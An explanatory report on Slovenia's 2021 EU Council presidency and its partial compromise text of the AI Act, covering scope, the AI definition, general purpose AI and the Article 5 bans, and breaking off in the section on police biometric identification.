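# Slovenia's 2021 EU Council presidency and the first compromise text of the AI Act

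## The presidency, the people who ran the file and how the text was drafted

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the final version followed in 2024. In between, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, in which ministers of the 27 member states meet, had to agree on the text. The Council's presidency passes to a different member state every six months. The presidency chairs the meetings and writes the compromise texts on which the member states try to agree. Slovenia held it from July to December 2021, and on 29 November it circulated the Council's first redraft of the Act, which was partial.

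Slovenia inherited the file from Portugal, which had chaired the first meetings on the proposal in the spring of 2021. Presidencies work in groups of three under a joint eighteen-month programme, and *How EU Council pandemic-trio-presidency fosters artificial intelligence* (Pató, 2021) explains that most of what any one country handles in its six months is already before the Council. Slovenia came last in a trio with Germany and Portugal. In their programme of June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its proposal, the three countries welcomed an earlier Commission white paper on AI and looked forward to a risk-based framework.

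### The proposal and its route through the Council

The proposal grades uses of AI by risk as unacceptable, high, and low or minimal, according to a briefing by the Council's press office reprinted in IEU Monitoring (2021). The law would ban a few practices. High-risk systems would have to meet mandatory requirements and pass a conformity assessment before going on the European market. Certain systems would be subject to transparency duties, and providers of systems that are not high-risk could sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. A new European Artificial Intelligence Board would sit above the national supervisors, and the Commission would run a database of stand-alone high-risk systems.

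Articles 1 to 4 of the AI Act contain the scope and definitions, and Annex I lists the techniques that count as AI. Article 5 contains the bans. Articles 6 and 7, with Annexes II and III, set out which systems are high-risk and how the Commission may add to the list. The requirements for those systems start at Article 8, and Articles 16 to 29 contain the duties of providers (those who develop a system and market it under their own name), users and others. A redraft that stops at Article 7 therefore deals with what the law covers and leaves these requirements and duties mostly unchanged.

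A file passes through three levels of the Council. National officials first examine it in a working party, in this case the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society (WP TELECOM). It then goes to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors. Coreper I, where the deputy ambassadors sit, handles telecommunications files. The last level is the ministers. Once they agree on a common position, which the Council calls a general approach, the presidency can start negotiating with the Parliament. Without a general approach, a presidency can still circulate a compromise text, which binds no one, or give ministers a progress report, which involves no vote on substance.

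Pató, writing on 1 June 2021, gave December as Slovenia's deadline for a joint position of the member states on the AI Act. A month later, *Slovenian Presidency of the Council of the EU* (2021), a guide from the political monitoring company Dods, listed the Act for the ministers' meeting of 3 December as "General approach / Progress report", so the weaker outcome, a progress report, was already a possibility. Slovenia achieved only a progress report, and the Council reached its general approach in December 2022, two presidencies later.

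The Parliament was in no position to press others to move faster. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the progress report that the presidency finished on 22 November, the Parliament's internal market committee had picked Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, as rapporteur (the member who steers a bill), but the Parliament had still not decided how to divide the file among its committees.

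### Who did what

Boštjan Koritnik, a lawyer and Slovenia's minister of public administration, was the presidency's political representative on the AI Act. According to *Panellist Bostjan Koritnik*, a biography on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, he graduated from Ljubljana's law faculty in 2005, worked in legal publishing for years, and returned to the faculty in 2015 as a teaching assistant and secretary. He had also worked with three crypto companies as a lawyer and co-founder. He became minister in March 2020. He chaired the ministers' debate on the Act in October 2021 and spoke for the presidency on it again in December.

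Slovenia had a second minister with a digital brief, Mark Boris Andrijanič, who was responsible for digital transformation. In the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 3 December 2021* (2021), Koritnik comments on the AI Act and Andrijanič on a separate debate about a declaration of digital rights.

Tamara Weingerl Požar was Slovenia's deputy permanent representative in Brussels, and GOV.SI's *Transparency register* lists her as the country's representative in Coreper I from February to December 2021. The presidency's representative normally chairs that committee, so she probably chaired it when it discussed the Act, though neither the register nor the Council's papers on the Act confirm this. GOV.SI's *State Secretary Weingerl Požar at the first meeting* (2026) reports that by July 2026 she was a state secretary, representing Slovenia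 among Europe ministers.

The people who did the detailed work are harder to identify. The Council's notices of meeting for WP TELECOM list three contact officials but no chair, and the two main Council papers name neither a chair nor the ministry's experts. Dods lists Tomas Tišler as Slovenia's counsellor for telecommunications and information society. It does not describe him as chair of the working party, though a counsellor with that portfolio would be an obvious choice.

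More is known about the Commission's side. The slides for two of the September meetings, which the Council filed under the title *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Council of the EU, 2021), carry the name of Kilian Gross of DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. The slides for 7 September cover the classification of high-risk systems, and those filed for 21 September cover the high-risk list and the duties of providers.

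### What Koritnik wanted from the Act

On a visit to Brussels in May 2021, Koritnik told Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, that the presidency's crucial task was "to establish a high level of confidence in artificial intelligence". He said development should be "human-focused", with the highest ethical standards. The Slovenian Ministry of Public Administration quotes both remarks in *Minister Boštjan Koritnik met with EU Commissioner for Internal Market Thierry Breton* (2021). The next day he met Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, and Peter Javorčik, director-general of the Council secretariat's department for transport, energy, environment and education. The ministry's account of that day, *Minister Koritnik presents the priorities of the Slovenian Presidency*, is mostly about digital services. Javorčik's department also mattered to the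 Act, and its code, TREE, is on both of the Council's main papers.

By the end of May, Koritnik was also talking about innovation. Pató summarises an interview at a POLITICO summit in which Koritnik backed the risk-based approach and wanted the same strict obligations to apply in every member state. He called the Commission's framework a good start, but said Europe needed "smart regulation" that would help innovation. Pató sets this against a familiar worry that the EU overregulates.

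Most of these aims were too general to guide changes to the wording, but one was more specific. In June, Koritnik presented his priorities to the other telecommunications ministers in Luxembourg and promised to focus on progress in the negotiations on an Act that would "formally define AI" and limit the risks of its wider use, according to the ministry's *Minister Boštjan Koritnik presents priorities of Slovenian Presidency at EU Telecommunications Council*. The definition became one of the main things the presidency rewrote. In July he appeared before the Parliament's internal market committee, and the ministry's *Minister Koritnik presents the priorities of the Presidency* records a warm welcome for the Commission's proposal because it set uniform rules and made everyone's obligations clear. Many member states later complained that the proposal did not make those obligations clear enough.

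In September the ministry and the Commission held a two-day conference on AI at Brdo pri Kranju. Koritnik sounded less certain there. He said legislators were entering "somewhat uncharted territory" and could learn what their choices might lead to only through wide and open discussion. The Slovenian Ministry of Public Administration's *Slovenia and EU on the path to the safe use of AI* (2021) calls the conference the first official event to discuss the Commission's package. It also gives Slovenia's reasons for thinking itself a fitting host: four decades of AI research, a new UNESCO-backed research centre in Ljubljana, and the chair of the Council of Europe's committee on AI (the Council of Europe is a separate human rights organisation with no part in EU lawmaking).

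### Reading the proposal

WP TELECOM held eight meetings under Slovenia to examine the Commission's proposal, the first on 6 July and the last on 16 November. These were readings more than negotiations. The Commission presented a block of articles, and delegations asked questions and gave first reactions.

The working party started slowly. The Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2021) scheduled one morning for the 6 July meeting, beginning with a talk on the Commission's work programme by Roberto Viola, who headed DG CNECT, followed by Articles 1 to 4. The working party returned to the Act two months later. The Council's notice for 7 September devoted the whole meeting to Articles 5 and 6 and Annex II, which cover the bans and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

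From there the blocks grew larger, and the Act often shared the day with other files. The Council of the EU's notice for 21 September lists Article 7, Annex III and Articles 16 to 23 after two other items, one of them on elections at the ITU. The Council's agenda for 5 October included Articles 24 to 39, and its agenda for 12 October included Articles 40 to 51 and 53 to 55. According to the Council's notice for 26 October, the Commission was to report on its public feedback exercise before the group took up Articles 56 to 59, 63 and 64 to 68. The Austrian Parliament's *Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society* (2021) records that the Commission's presentation for 9 November dealt with Articles 60 to 62 and 70 to 72. The last articles, 73 to 85, are the third item in the Council's notice for 16 November.

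Articles 8 to 15, the requirements for high-risk systems, appear on none of these agendas. The working party had dealt with them under Portugal, when they were on the Council of the EU's agenda for 20 May, about a month after the proposal came out. Portugal had also given the group a first look at the scope and the definitions of AI system, provider and user, which were on the Council's agenda for 9 June. Delegations were therefore seeing the hardest definitions for the second time when Slovenia opened with Articles 1 to 4 in July.

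Alongside the working party's meetings, the presidency ran five online workshops between 15 July and 7 October. Their agendas followed those of the meetings. The meeting notices set the format at "1+0", one seat per delegation, while the workshops were open to experts in the national capitals, who could ask detailed questions about what the Commission had presented. A separate workshop on 30 September dealt with policing and justice.

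### The ministers' debate in October

Halfway through the reading, Koritnik discussed the Act with his fellow ministers in a half-day video conference devoted solely to it. This was the ministers' first in-depth debate on the Act. The Council of the EU's participant list, *Informal videoconference of Ministers responsible for Telecommunications* (2021), shows that Vestager and Breton attended for the Commission. Several countries sent officials or deputy ambassadors instead of ministers.

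The presidency's background paper contained two groups of questions for ministers. The first, on design, covered whether they saw a need for a single, systematic EU approach, whether one horizontal law (one that applies across all sectors) was the right way to provide it, and whether the framework would give legal certainty and workable enforcement. The second, on putting the law into practice, covered the balance between innovation and supervision, help for small firms through measures such as regulatory sandboxes (where companies test systems under supervision), and whether the EU should harmonise its support for AI research and uptake. IEU Monitoring's reprint of the briefing has the full list, which includes no questions about the definition of AI or its use by police.

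The Council of the EU's *Informal video conference of telecommunications ministers, 14 October 2021* (2021) reports that ministers backed a horizontal law and the risk-based approach, but that delegations wanted more discussion of the scope, the key definitions and law enforcement. They also wanted light governance and low costs for small companies. Koritnik saw "clear support for one comprehensive law on artificial intelligence" and described the law as a model for the world, as the EU's data protection regulation had been. The presidency said it aimed to present a compromise proposal in November.

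The progress report describes the same guidance slightly differently, leaving out law enforcement and adding a demand for precise and technically feasible requirements for high-risk systems. The difference matters because the November text covered scope, definitions and police use of biometric identification, but did not get to those requirements.

Koritnik's summary was also more positive than the written record. In the comments the presidency was collecting at the time, the Czech Republic still doubted the horizontal approach and thought nobody had shown that sector-by-sector rules would fail. Slovakia wanted the Council's lawyers to check whether the proposal had a sufficient legal basis.

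The presidency's own papers date the debate to 15 October, which is almost certainly wrong. The Council's results page and list of participants give 14 October, as does Agence Europe's *EU Member States start discussions on artificial intelligence*. A photo caption in Euronews' *EU's artificial intelligence law should serve as 'model across the globe'* (2021) describes Koritnik hosting the debate from Ljubljana on "Thursday 14 October 2021". The Dutch delegation, which took part, also gave the date as the 14th.

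### Written comments and the text of 29 November

To start drafting, the presidency asked delegations for written comments and suggested wording on Articles 1 to 29. The progress report dates the request to 5 October. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the compromise text with its cover note, gives 12 October, with replies due by the 26th. Either date is plausible, because WP TELECOM met on both days and had got past Article 29 by the end of the 5 October meeting. Delegations therefore had either three weeks or two to reply.

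The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table the secretariat updated on 18 November, consolidates the member states' replies. Slovakia wrote that the short deadline and the number of articles had kept it from proposing any wording, so it sent only comments. It also entered a general scrutiny reservation, which in the Council means that a state has not finished examining a text and does not want others to count on its agreement. Denmark also had a reservation and was still coordinating at home. It had concentrated on the scope and the definition of AI, arguing that the Council should find common ground on those before turning to the rest. The Netherlands, which had a caretaker government, urged the Council to put "thoroughness and quality" before speed. Belgium wanted to test the rules in practice with the companies and authorities they would affect.

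According to both presidency papers, 18 member states replied. The table lists 17: Portugal, Poland, Bulgaria, Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Italy, Malta, Latvia, Austria, Estonia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium, Spain, France, Sweden and Finland. The eighteenth may have replied separately or too late to be included in the table, but none of the three documents identifies it. Germany is the largest member state missing from the list.

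The presidency had asked about 29 articles and redrafted the first seven, together with Annexes I to III. The cover note cites "time constraints" for the omission of Articles 8 to 22 but gives no reason for leaving out Articles 23 to 29, of which only Article 29 was changed. It also lists changes to Articles 13, 18, 58, 62, 73 and 84 and a new Article 52a, which follow from the changes to the first seven. The explanation about time is believable, since comments were due on 26 October, the working party was still on its first reading until 16 November, and the text went out only eleven days after the table of comments. Starting with the first seven articles was also sensible, because nobody can judge whether a requirement is too heavy without knowing which systems have to meet it.

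Delegations had little time to study the compromise text before the working party met on 30 November. The presidency's progress report, finished on 22 November, already summarised the text, but the sentence about presenting it to delegations was still in square brackets. On 25 November, the Council of the EU's notice for the meeting marked the text as "to follow". It came out on 29 November, and the working party had it on its agenda the next morning.

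## Which AI systems the text covered: scope, definition and general purpose AI

The AI Act's coverage depended mainly on three provisions of the text that delegations discussed on 30 November: Article 2 on scope, the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), and the new Article 52a on general purpose systems. Slovenia changed all three, mostly to narrow that coverage.

### Scope

The Commission's proposal applied to providers and users. Slovenia added importers, distributors, authorised representatives (the EU agents of foreign providers) and manufacturers that sell an AI system with their own product under their own name. This mostly brought Article 2 into line with later articles, which already placed duties on such firms. Denmark had pointed out the mismatch in the Council of the EU's table of comments.

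Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022), in *Proposed EU AI Act*, saw a much bigger change, one that "de facto makes the legislation global". They base this on a passage in recital 11 about an EU firm that hires a foreign one to run an AI system. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before a law's articles and create no duties themselves.) But the same passage was already in the Commission's April 2021 proposal, so Slovenia did not introduce the Act's reach abroad.

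The most important change was to Article 2(3). The Commission had excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and Slovenia extended this to "military or national security purposes". The cover note to the compromise text cites the EU treaty, under which national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. At least nine states had asked for an exclusion of this kind. According to France, the Commission thought national security was outside the Act anyway, but several institutions feared that the EU's Court of Justice would disagree. Sweden shared this fear and cited recent judgments of the court.

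Slovenia used the exact wording that Estonia and Belgium had proposed, a cautious choice because it kept the word "exclusively". Sweden argued that very few systems serve national security or defence alone. The Czech Republic gave the example of a military air and space defence system that could also be used against a natural object on a collision course. It also complained that the Commission's wording exempted systems that a security agency built itself but not those it bought. Sweden and Denmark wanted to exempt the activity itself, whether a public body or a private company carried it out. Malta disagreed with all of them and wanted the Act to cover military systems too, with exemptions only after a public consultation and a human rights impact assessment.

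The Commission's recital 12 had excluded military systems only where their use fell under the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy. Slovenia replaced that condition with a justification that international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. Following an Estonian suggestion, it also added that a system built only for military purposes comes under the Act once somebody uses it for anything else. The text has no such sentence for national security, so an intelligence service could build a face recognition system for itself, pass it on to the police, and argue that the system was still exempt because it was "developed" for national security.

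Malgieri and Tiani (2021), in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, also worried that developers of biometric systems for security purposes would ignore the Act's safeguards from the start, and that the systems would therefore make more errors. Kazim and colleagues called "national security" extremely vague and thought that states might rely on the exemption to carry out mass surveillance. ECNL (2022), a civil society group, found even "military purposes" unclear.

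Slovenia also added two exclusions for research that were not in the Commission's Article 2. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems, and their output, developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(7) exempts research on AI systems as long as it does not lead to a system being placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) would exempt a university's model for studying proteins, but not a commercial diagnostic tool that a hospital uses in a clinical study, because under recital 12a any other AI system remains subject to the Act even when researchers use it.

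The research exclusion is harder to apply in company laboratories, because Recital 12a applies the Act to product research "insofar as" it leads to a marketed system, and a company may not know whether it will until the research is over. Kazim and colleagues welcomed the exclusion but expected some firms to present work with a definite purpose as research. Malgieri and Tiani were more worried about the people on whom researchers might test emotion recognition or pseudoscientific biometric categorisation. They suggested giving researchers access to regulatory sandboxes instead.

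On national security, the Council later moved towards the positions of Sweden and Denmark. Its general approach of December 2022, drafted under the Czech presidency, exempted military, defence and national security activities regardless of who carries them out. Article 2(3) of the 2024 law keeps this exemption, but only for systems that serve those purposes exclusively. A recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* brings military, defence and national security systems, including the intelligence service's face recognition system, under the Act when they are used for other purposes, such as law enforcement, even temporarily. Slovenia's research exclusions survive with small changes in Articles 2(6) and 2(8), although Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 2 has applied since February 2025.

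### The definition of an AI system

The Commission's proposal defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique from Annex I and could generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Annex I listed three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

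Many member states thought this covered far too much. Austria wrote that it would classify almost any modern software code as AI, and Estonia wrote that it included "much that is considered just IT". Belgium pointed out that randomised controlled trials in medicine count as a statistical approach. Ireland was concerned that it would cover ordinary automated processes.

Slovenia replaced the definition with a test in three parts. An AI system is a system that:

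1. receives data and inputs from machines, people or both;
2. works out ("infers") how to reach objectives that people have set, by learning, reasoning or modelling with the techniques in Annex I; and
3. generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence the environments it interacts with.

The first part is close to the OECD's definition, which Portugal had offered as a model. The third mentions "generative AI systems" in brackets, a year before ChatGPT came out. The definition no longer includes the word "software", and Kazim and colleagues could not see why, but the member states' comments suggest a reason. Italy had objected, in its reply to the Council of the EU, that a definition centred on software might miss AI that is purely hardware, and Spain wanted it to cover neuromorphic computing (chips modelled on the brain).

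The second part does the narrowing. Three simple systems show how far it goes:

| System | Commission's definition | Slovenia's definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A spreadsheet that approves any refund under €50 | Unclear. It is software and produces a decision, but one if-then rule is an Annex I technique only if "logic-based approaches" has a very wide meaning | Outside. A person has already decided how to reach the objective, and the spreadsheet applies the rule |
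| An expert system that combines hundreds of rules written by doctors to suggest a diagnosis | Inside. Annex I lists expert systems by name | Inside. It infers by reasoning, with a technique in Annex I |
| A classifier trained on old emails to recognise spam | Inside. It uses machine learning | Inside. It infers by learning |

People wrote all the rules in both the spreadsheet and the expert system, but the expert system works out which rules to combine. It is unclear when a spreadsheet with many nested conditions would start to do the same. Denmark had asked for a recital stating that codified rules with defined inputs and outputs are not AI. That would have helped, but Slovenia's recital 6 only contrasts AI with "more classic software systems and programming".

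Slovenia left Annex I unchanged, so statistical approaches stayed on its list of techniques. The definition remained narrower for fixed rules, because a system has to infer as well as use a listed technique, but much of the narrowing was lost for statistics. Suppose the refund spreadsheet also fits a straight line to last year's claims and uses it to predict which new ones are fraudulent. Fitting a line is a statistical approach, and it is hard to deny that it is also "modelling", so the spreadsheet now probably counts as AI. Poland, the Czech Republic and Denmark had all wanted to exclude ordinary statistics. Slovakia had doubted that any true AI system used only techniques from the annex's last group, which includes statistics, and had asked for an example.

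Portugal had a more basic objection to the annex. The annex's title limits it to AI techniques, so the definition is circular if AI means whatever uses those techniques. The November text had the same problem. Malgieri and Tiani reported that the presidency had narrowed the definition, while Kazim and colleagues thought it could still be read as all-encompassing. Both have a point, but "all-encompassing" goes too far because the definition no longer covered simple rules.

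Denmark, Spain and Poland had also wanted autonomy to be part of the definition. Slovenia left it in recital 6, where the Commission had described it as something AI systems can have to varying degrees. The Commission also kept its power to update Annex I by delegated act. Denmark had asked for the Council lawyers' opinion on this power, because the EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law, and the definition of AI was among the most essential parts of the Act.

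France largely kept Slovenia's definition. The Czech presidency then removed Annex I and statistics, limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and added autonomy. The definition in the 2024 law, which has applied since February 2025, has no list of techniques but keeps Slovenia's word "infers". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system's objectives can be implicit, so people no longer have to define them. Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people, much as Denmark had asked. The definition excludes the refund rule and covers the spam classifier. It probably covers the expert system too, because the recital includes inference from encoded knowledge.

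### General purpose AI and the missing purpose

The Commission's proposal had no rules for general purpose AI. It attached most duties to a system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system is high-risk, for example, if its provider intends it for scoring people's credit. A system that can write, translate and answer questions does not fit this scheme well.

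At least three member states noticed the problem in their comments to the Council of the EU. Slovakia doubted that a provider could always specify a purpose, and wrote that if the Act was meant to exclude general purpose software for that reason, it should do so explicitly. Estonia gave GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, as an example of a system with many potential purposes. Estonia wanted to replace "intended purpose" with "foreseeable use", so that a provider would have to prevent harm from any use it could reasonably foresee. Spain, by contrast, thought that nobody could foresee every misuse of a general model that a "myriad of providers" would build on. It proposed a definition under which the purpose of such a system is determined only when someone deploys it.

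Slovenia's solution was close to Spain's. It added to Article 3(12) that general purpose systems "shall not be considered as having an intended purpose". Without an intended purpose, such a system could not match any entry on the high-risk list, because the entries described what systems were intended for. Article 52a(1) went further, providing that selling, supplying or using a general purpose system did not, by itself, make the system subject to any provision of the Act. Under Article 52a(4), this applied whether or not the system was open source.

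Under Article 52a(2), anyone who markets a general purpose AI system under their own name for a purpose covered by the Act, or uses it for one, becomes its provider. Article 52a(3) applies the same rule to anyone who builds such a system into another, even without modifying it. Slovenia also added a point to Article 28, under which anyone who makes an ordinary AI system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider. The cover note does not list this addition.

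Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a note from the day the text came out, describes general purpose systems as exempt unless combined with high-risk applications. This slightly overstates the exemption, since Article 52a refers to any purpose that brings a system under the Act, not only high-risk ones.

The articles do not define "general purpose". Recital 70a describes systems that perform "generally applicable functions" and lists image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. A speech recogniser does only one thing, so "general purpose" seems to mean that many products can use the system, not that the system can do many things. Kazim and colleagues noted that a deepfake generator, which makes realistic fake images or recordings, might qualify, and they thought it should not.

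### A language system in a credit-scoring tool

Suppose a developer sells access to a general language system. A software firm builds it into a tool that reads loan applications and scores the applicants. The firm sells the tool to a bank under its own name. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list.

The articles place no obligations on the developer. The only request specific to providers of general purpose systems is in recital 70a, which says they "should cooperate, as appropriate" with those who build on or use their systems, and with the authorities. Recital 60 has similar wording about suppliers of software and pre-trained models. No article makes this cooperation mandatory, so the developer would not breach the Act by refusing to answer the software firm's questions.

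The software firm is the provider and has nearly all the obligations. Before selling the tool, it has to meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, set up a quality management system, write the technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment, register the tool in the EU database and put the CE mark on it. Afterwards it has to monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents. Some of these obligations require knowledge that only the developer has. Article 15, for instance, requires protection, where appropriate, against attackers who tamper with the training data, most of which the developer assembled.

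The bank is the user, so under Article 29 it has to follow the instructions, make sure that any input data it controls are relevant, keep the logs it controls, and, if it sees a serious risk, stop using the tool and tell the provider. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules that banking law already imposes.

If the bank skips the software firm and its staff ask the general system to score applicants, the bank becomes the provider, because Article 52a(2) includes anyone who "uses" such a system for a regulated purpose. It can then also meet some of the provider's duties through banking law, including the duty to have a quality management system. But it would still need technical documentation for a system it had neither built nor changed.

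### The case for the exemption and what replaced it

The best argument for the exemption is that risk depends on use. The developer of a language system cannot know whether customers will use it to score borrowers or to write recipes, but a firm that uses it for credit scoring knows that it is doing so. Kazim and colleagues welcomed the exemption on these grounds, although they misread "AIA", the Council's abbreviation for the Act, as "Algorithm Impact Assessment". Their point that nobody can assess harm without considering the use does not depend on that misreading. Portugal had also warned against treating every contributor to open-source AI as a provider with full duties. Malgieri and Tiani accepted that the change could mean more clarity and lighter burdens for developers.

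Critics object that the duties fall on firms that cannot inspect the system. If a hundred firms build on the same language system and it is biased against some group, each has to discover the bias separately, and perhaps none can correct it at the source. Malgieri and Tiani feared "protection gaps and fewer design duties". Kazim and colleagues welcomed the approach but observed that almost every controversial system is built on a general purpose one. They wanted some monitoring of general purpose systems throughout their lifecycle and thought these systems might even be the right point at which to regulate.

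The argument that risk depends on use justifies a narrower exemption than the one Slovenia gave. It is a good reason not to classify a language system as high-risk before anyone has decided how to use it. But a developer can describe the system's training data, test results and known limits without knowing who its customers will be, and the software firm needs this information. Putting the duty to cooperate in an article would have met much of the objection while keeping the rest of the exemption.

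France reversed this policy in May 2022. It dropped Article 52a and proposed that general purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes meet part of the high-risk requirements. The Czech presidency kept this principle in the general approach but left the Commission to decide later how the requirements would apply.

The 2024 law regulates general purpose models as well as the systems built on them. Under Article 53, a model's provider must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose a systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model could pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and Article 52 requires its provider to notify the Commission.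 Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Article 54 requires non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice to help providers comply.

Article 25 keeps Slovenia's rule that anyone who turns a general purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The software firm in the example would still be responsible for its credit-scoring tool, but the developer now has to help. Article 53 entitles the firm to information about the model, and Article 25 requires a written agreement with suppliers on the information and technical access that the firm needs.

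The duties for general purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have two more years to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026. Article 25 belongs to the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. The developer therefore already has duties for its model, but the software firm's duties as the provider of a high-risk tool have not yet begun.

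## Prohibited practices and the high-risk list

Slovenia's compromise text widened the Article 5 bans on manipulation, exploitation and social scoring, but gave the police more grounds for identifying people by their faces in public. It also lengthened the high-risk list in Annex III, though it removed one police tool.

### Manipulation and exploitation

The Commission's proposal banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. A second ban covered systems that do this by exploiting a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. In both bans Slovenia replaced "in order to" with "with the objective to or the effect of", so a system could be banned even if nobody meant it to distort behaviour.

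In July 2021, Kilian Gross of the Commission gave an example of subliminal manipulation in slides reproduced in GOV.SI's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An inaudible sound in lorry cabs pushes drivers to keep going for longer than is safe, and AI finds the most effective frequency. If the maker only wanted to keep drivers alert and the longer hours were a side effect, the Commission's wording would probably not cover the system, but Slovenia's would.

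In the Council of the EU's table of comments, Estonia proposed that a provider must intend to distort behaviour but need not intend any harm. Recital 16 of the compromise text adopts the point about harm, and Article 5 goes further than Estonia proposed by making the effect of distorting behaviour sufficient. The recital also keeps a sentence from the Commission's proposal about when one may not presume an intention to distort behaviour, which fits badly with a test that no longer requires intention. Slovenia did add that outside factors excuse only a provider or user who could not reasonably have foreseen and mitigated them.

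Spain thought "likely to cause" harm was too open and suggested "reasonably likely", which Slovenia adopted. Other requests failed. Denmark, Belgium, Poland and Sweden wanted a clearer definition of subliminal techniques. Slovakia wanted to drop the harm condition because harm is hard to prove. The Czech Republic pointed out that people differ in what harms them psychologically, and that EU audiovisual law already bans subliminal advertising whether or not it causes harm.

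Slovenia also extended the ban on exploitation to protect people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. Malgieri and Tiani welcomed this as a possible response to critics who had found the proposal too soft on companies that manipulate consumers. But the harm still had to be physical or psychological. The ban would not apply to a lender that used AI to find people deep in debt and push expensive loans on them, if they lost only money. Austria and Sweden had asked for financial harm to count, but Recital 16 leaves it to consumer law, which already bans unfair commercial practices.

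The 2024 law keeps the terms "objective", "effect" and "reasonably likely", as well as the reference to social or economic situation. It replaces physical or psychological harm with "significant harm", which can be financial according to its recitals, so the ban could now cover the lender. It also adds manipulative and deceptive techniques to the subliminal ones, but requires that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.

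### Social scoring

The Commission wanted to ban public authorities, and anyone acting for them, from using AI to score people's trustworthiness on the basis of their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban would apply if the score led to bad treatment that was in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour. Gross's example was a system that flags children as at risk because their parents have divorced or missed a doctor's appointment.

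Slovenia deleted the reference to public authorities and the word "trustworthiness" from the ban on social scoring, so any evaluation or classification of people could fall under it. Unlike the Commission's version, Slovenia's would cover a letting agency that rejects tenants because of a score based on their social media posts.

The Council of the EU's compromise text would let a bank keep scoring borrowers on their repayment history. Recital 17 protects lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, and credit scoring is on the high-risk list, where it would not need to be if the Act banned it. It is less clear whether an insurer could set premiums by customers' shopping habits. The insurer has a specific purpose, but the data comes from a context that may be unrelated, and the text does not settle which consideration takes precedence.

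The 2024 law keeps both of Slovenia's deletions. Like the other bans in Article 5, this one has applied since February 2025.

### What interior and justice ministers wanted

The proposal's fourth ban would have stopped the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. For example, they could not compare every face that passes a camera with a database of wanted people. They could still use the technology to search for victims of crime, prevent certain threats, or find people suspected of serious offences.

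At a meeting in June 2021, Slovenia's interior minister, Aleš Hojs, supported EU rules on AI but wanted them to consider "the specific needs of law enforcement" (GOV.SI, *EU home affairs ministers finally gather in person to discuss Schengen future*, 2021). The following month he hosted his EU counterparts at Brdo, where the programme was to include a practical demonstration of how the Act would affect their work.

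The Council of the EU's progress report wrongly dates the July discussions to 17 and 18 July, a Saturday and a Sunday. GOV.SI's *Informal meeting of justice and home affairs ministers* (2021) gives 15 July for home affairs and 16 July for justice. The Permanent Representation of Hungary to the EU's *Informal meeting of home affairs ministers* (2021) confirms the first date, and Agence Europe's *Commission reminds Member States of its priorities in use of artificial intelligence* confirms the second. According to Agence Europe, the justice ministers also discussed the use of biometric identification in public places.

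Home affairs ministers asked for a closer assessment of how the Act would affect policing, and the presidency responded with the workshop of 30 September. Most of the Council of the EU's *The proposed AI Regulation* (2021) consists of questions that member states submitted for the workshop. These included whether the exceptions were realistic, whether the police should be limited to them in sensitive places such as parts of airports, and why the Act should treat police systems as high-risk but not the same systems in private hands. Other questions were practical, such as who counts as the provider when one police force retrains another's software.

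*Justice aspects of Artificial intelligence in the context of the proposal* (Council of the EU, 2021), written for a committee of senior officials, noted that the high-risk entry for AI that "assists" judges set no threshold for how much a system must influence the judge's decision. In mid-September, Koritnik said that justice and interior ministers would still have a say on the Act (Kroet, 2021, *EU justice ministers will have say in AI legal-framework talks, Koritnik says*).

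### Police use of real-time biometric identification

The November text changed the police provisions on several of these points. The presidency's papers do not link any particular change to a minister or to the workshop. Some influence is likely, however, because the progress report lists biometric identification and the high-risk categories among the subjects discussed at the workshop.

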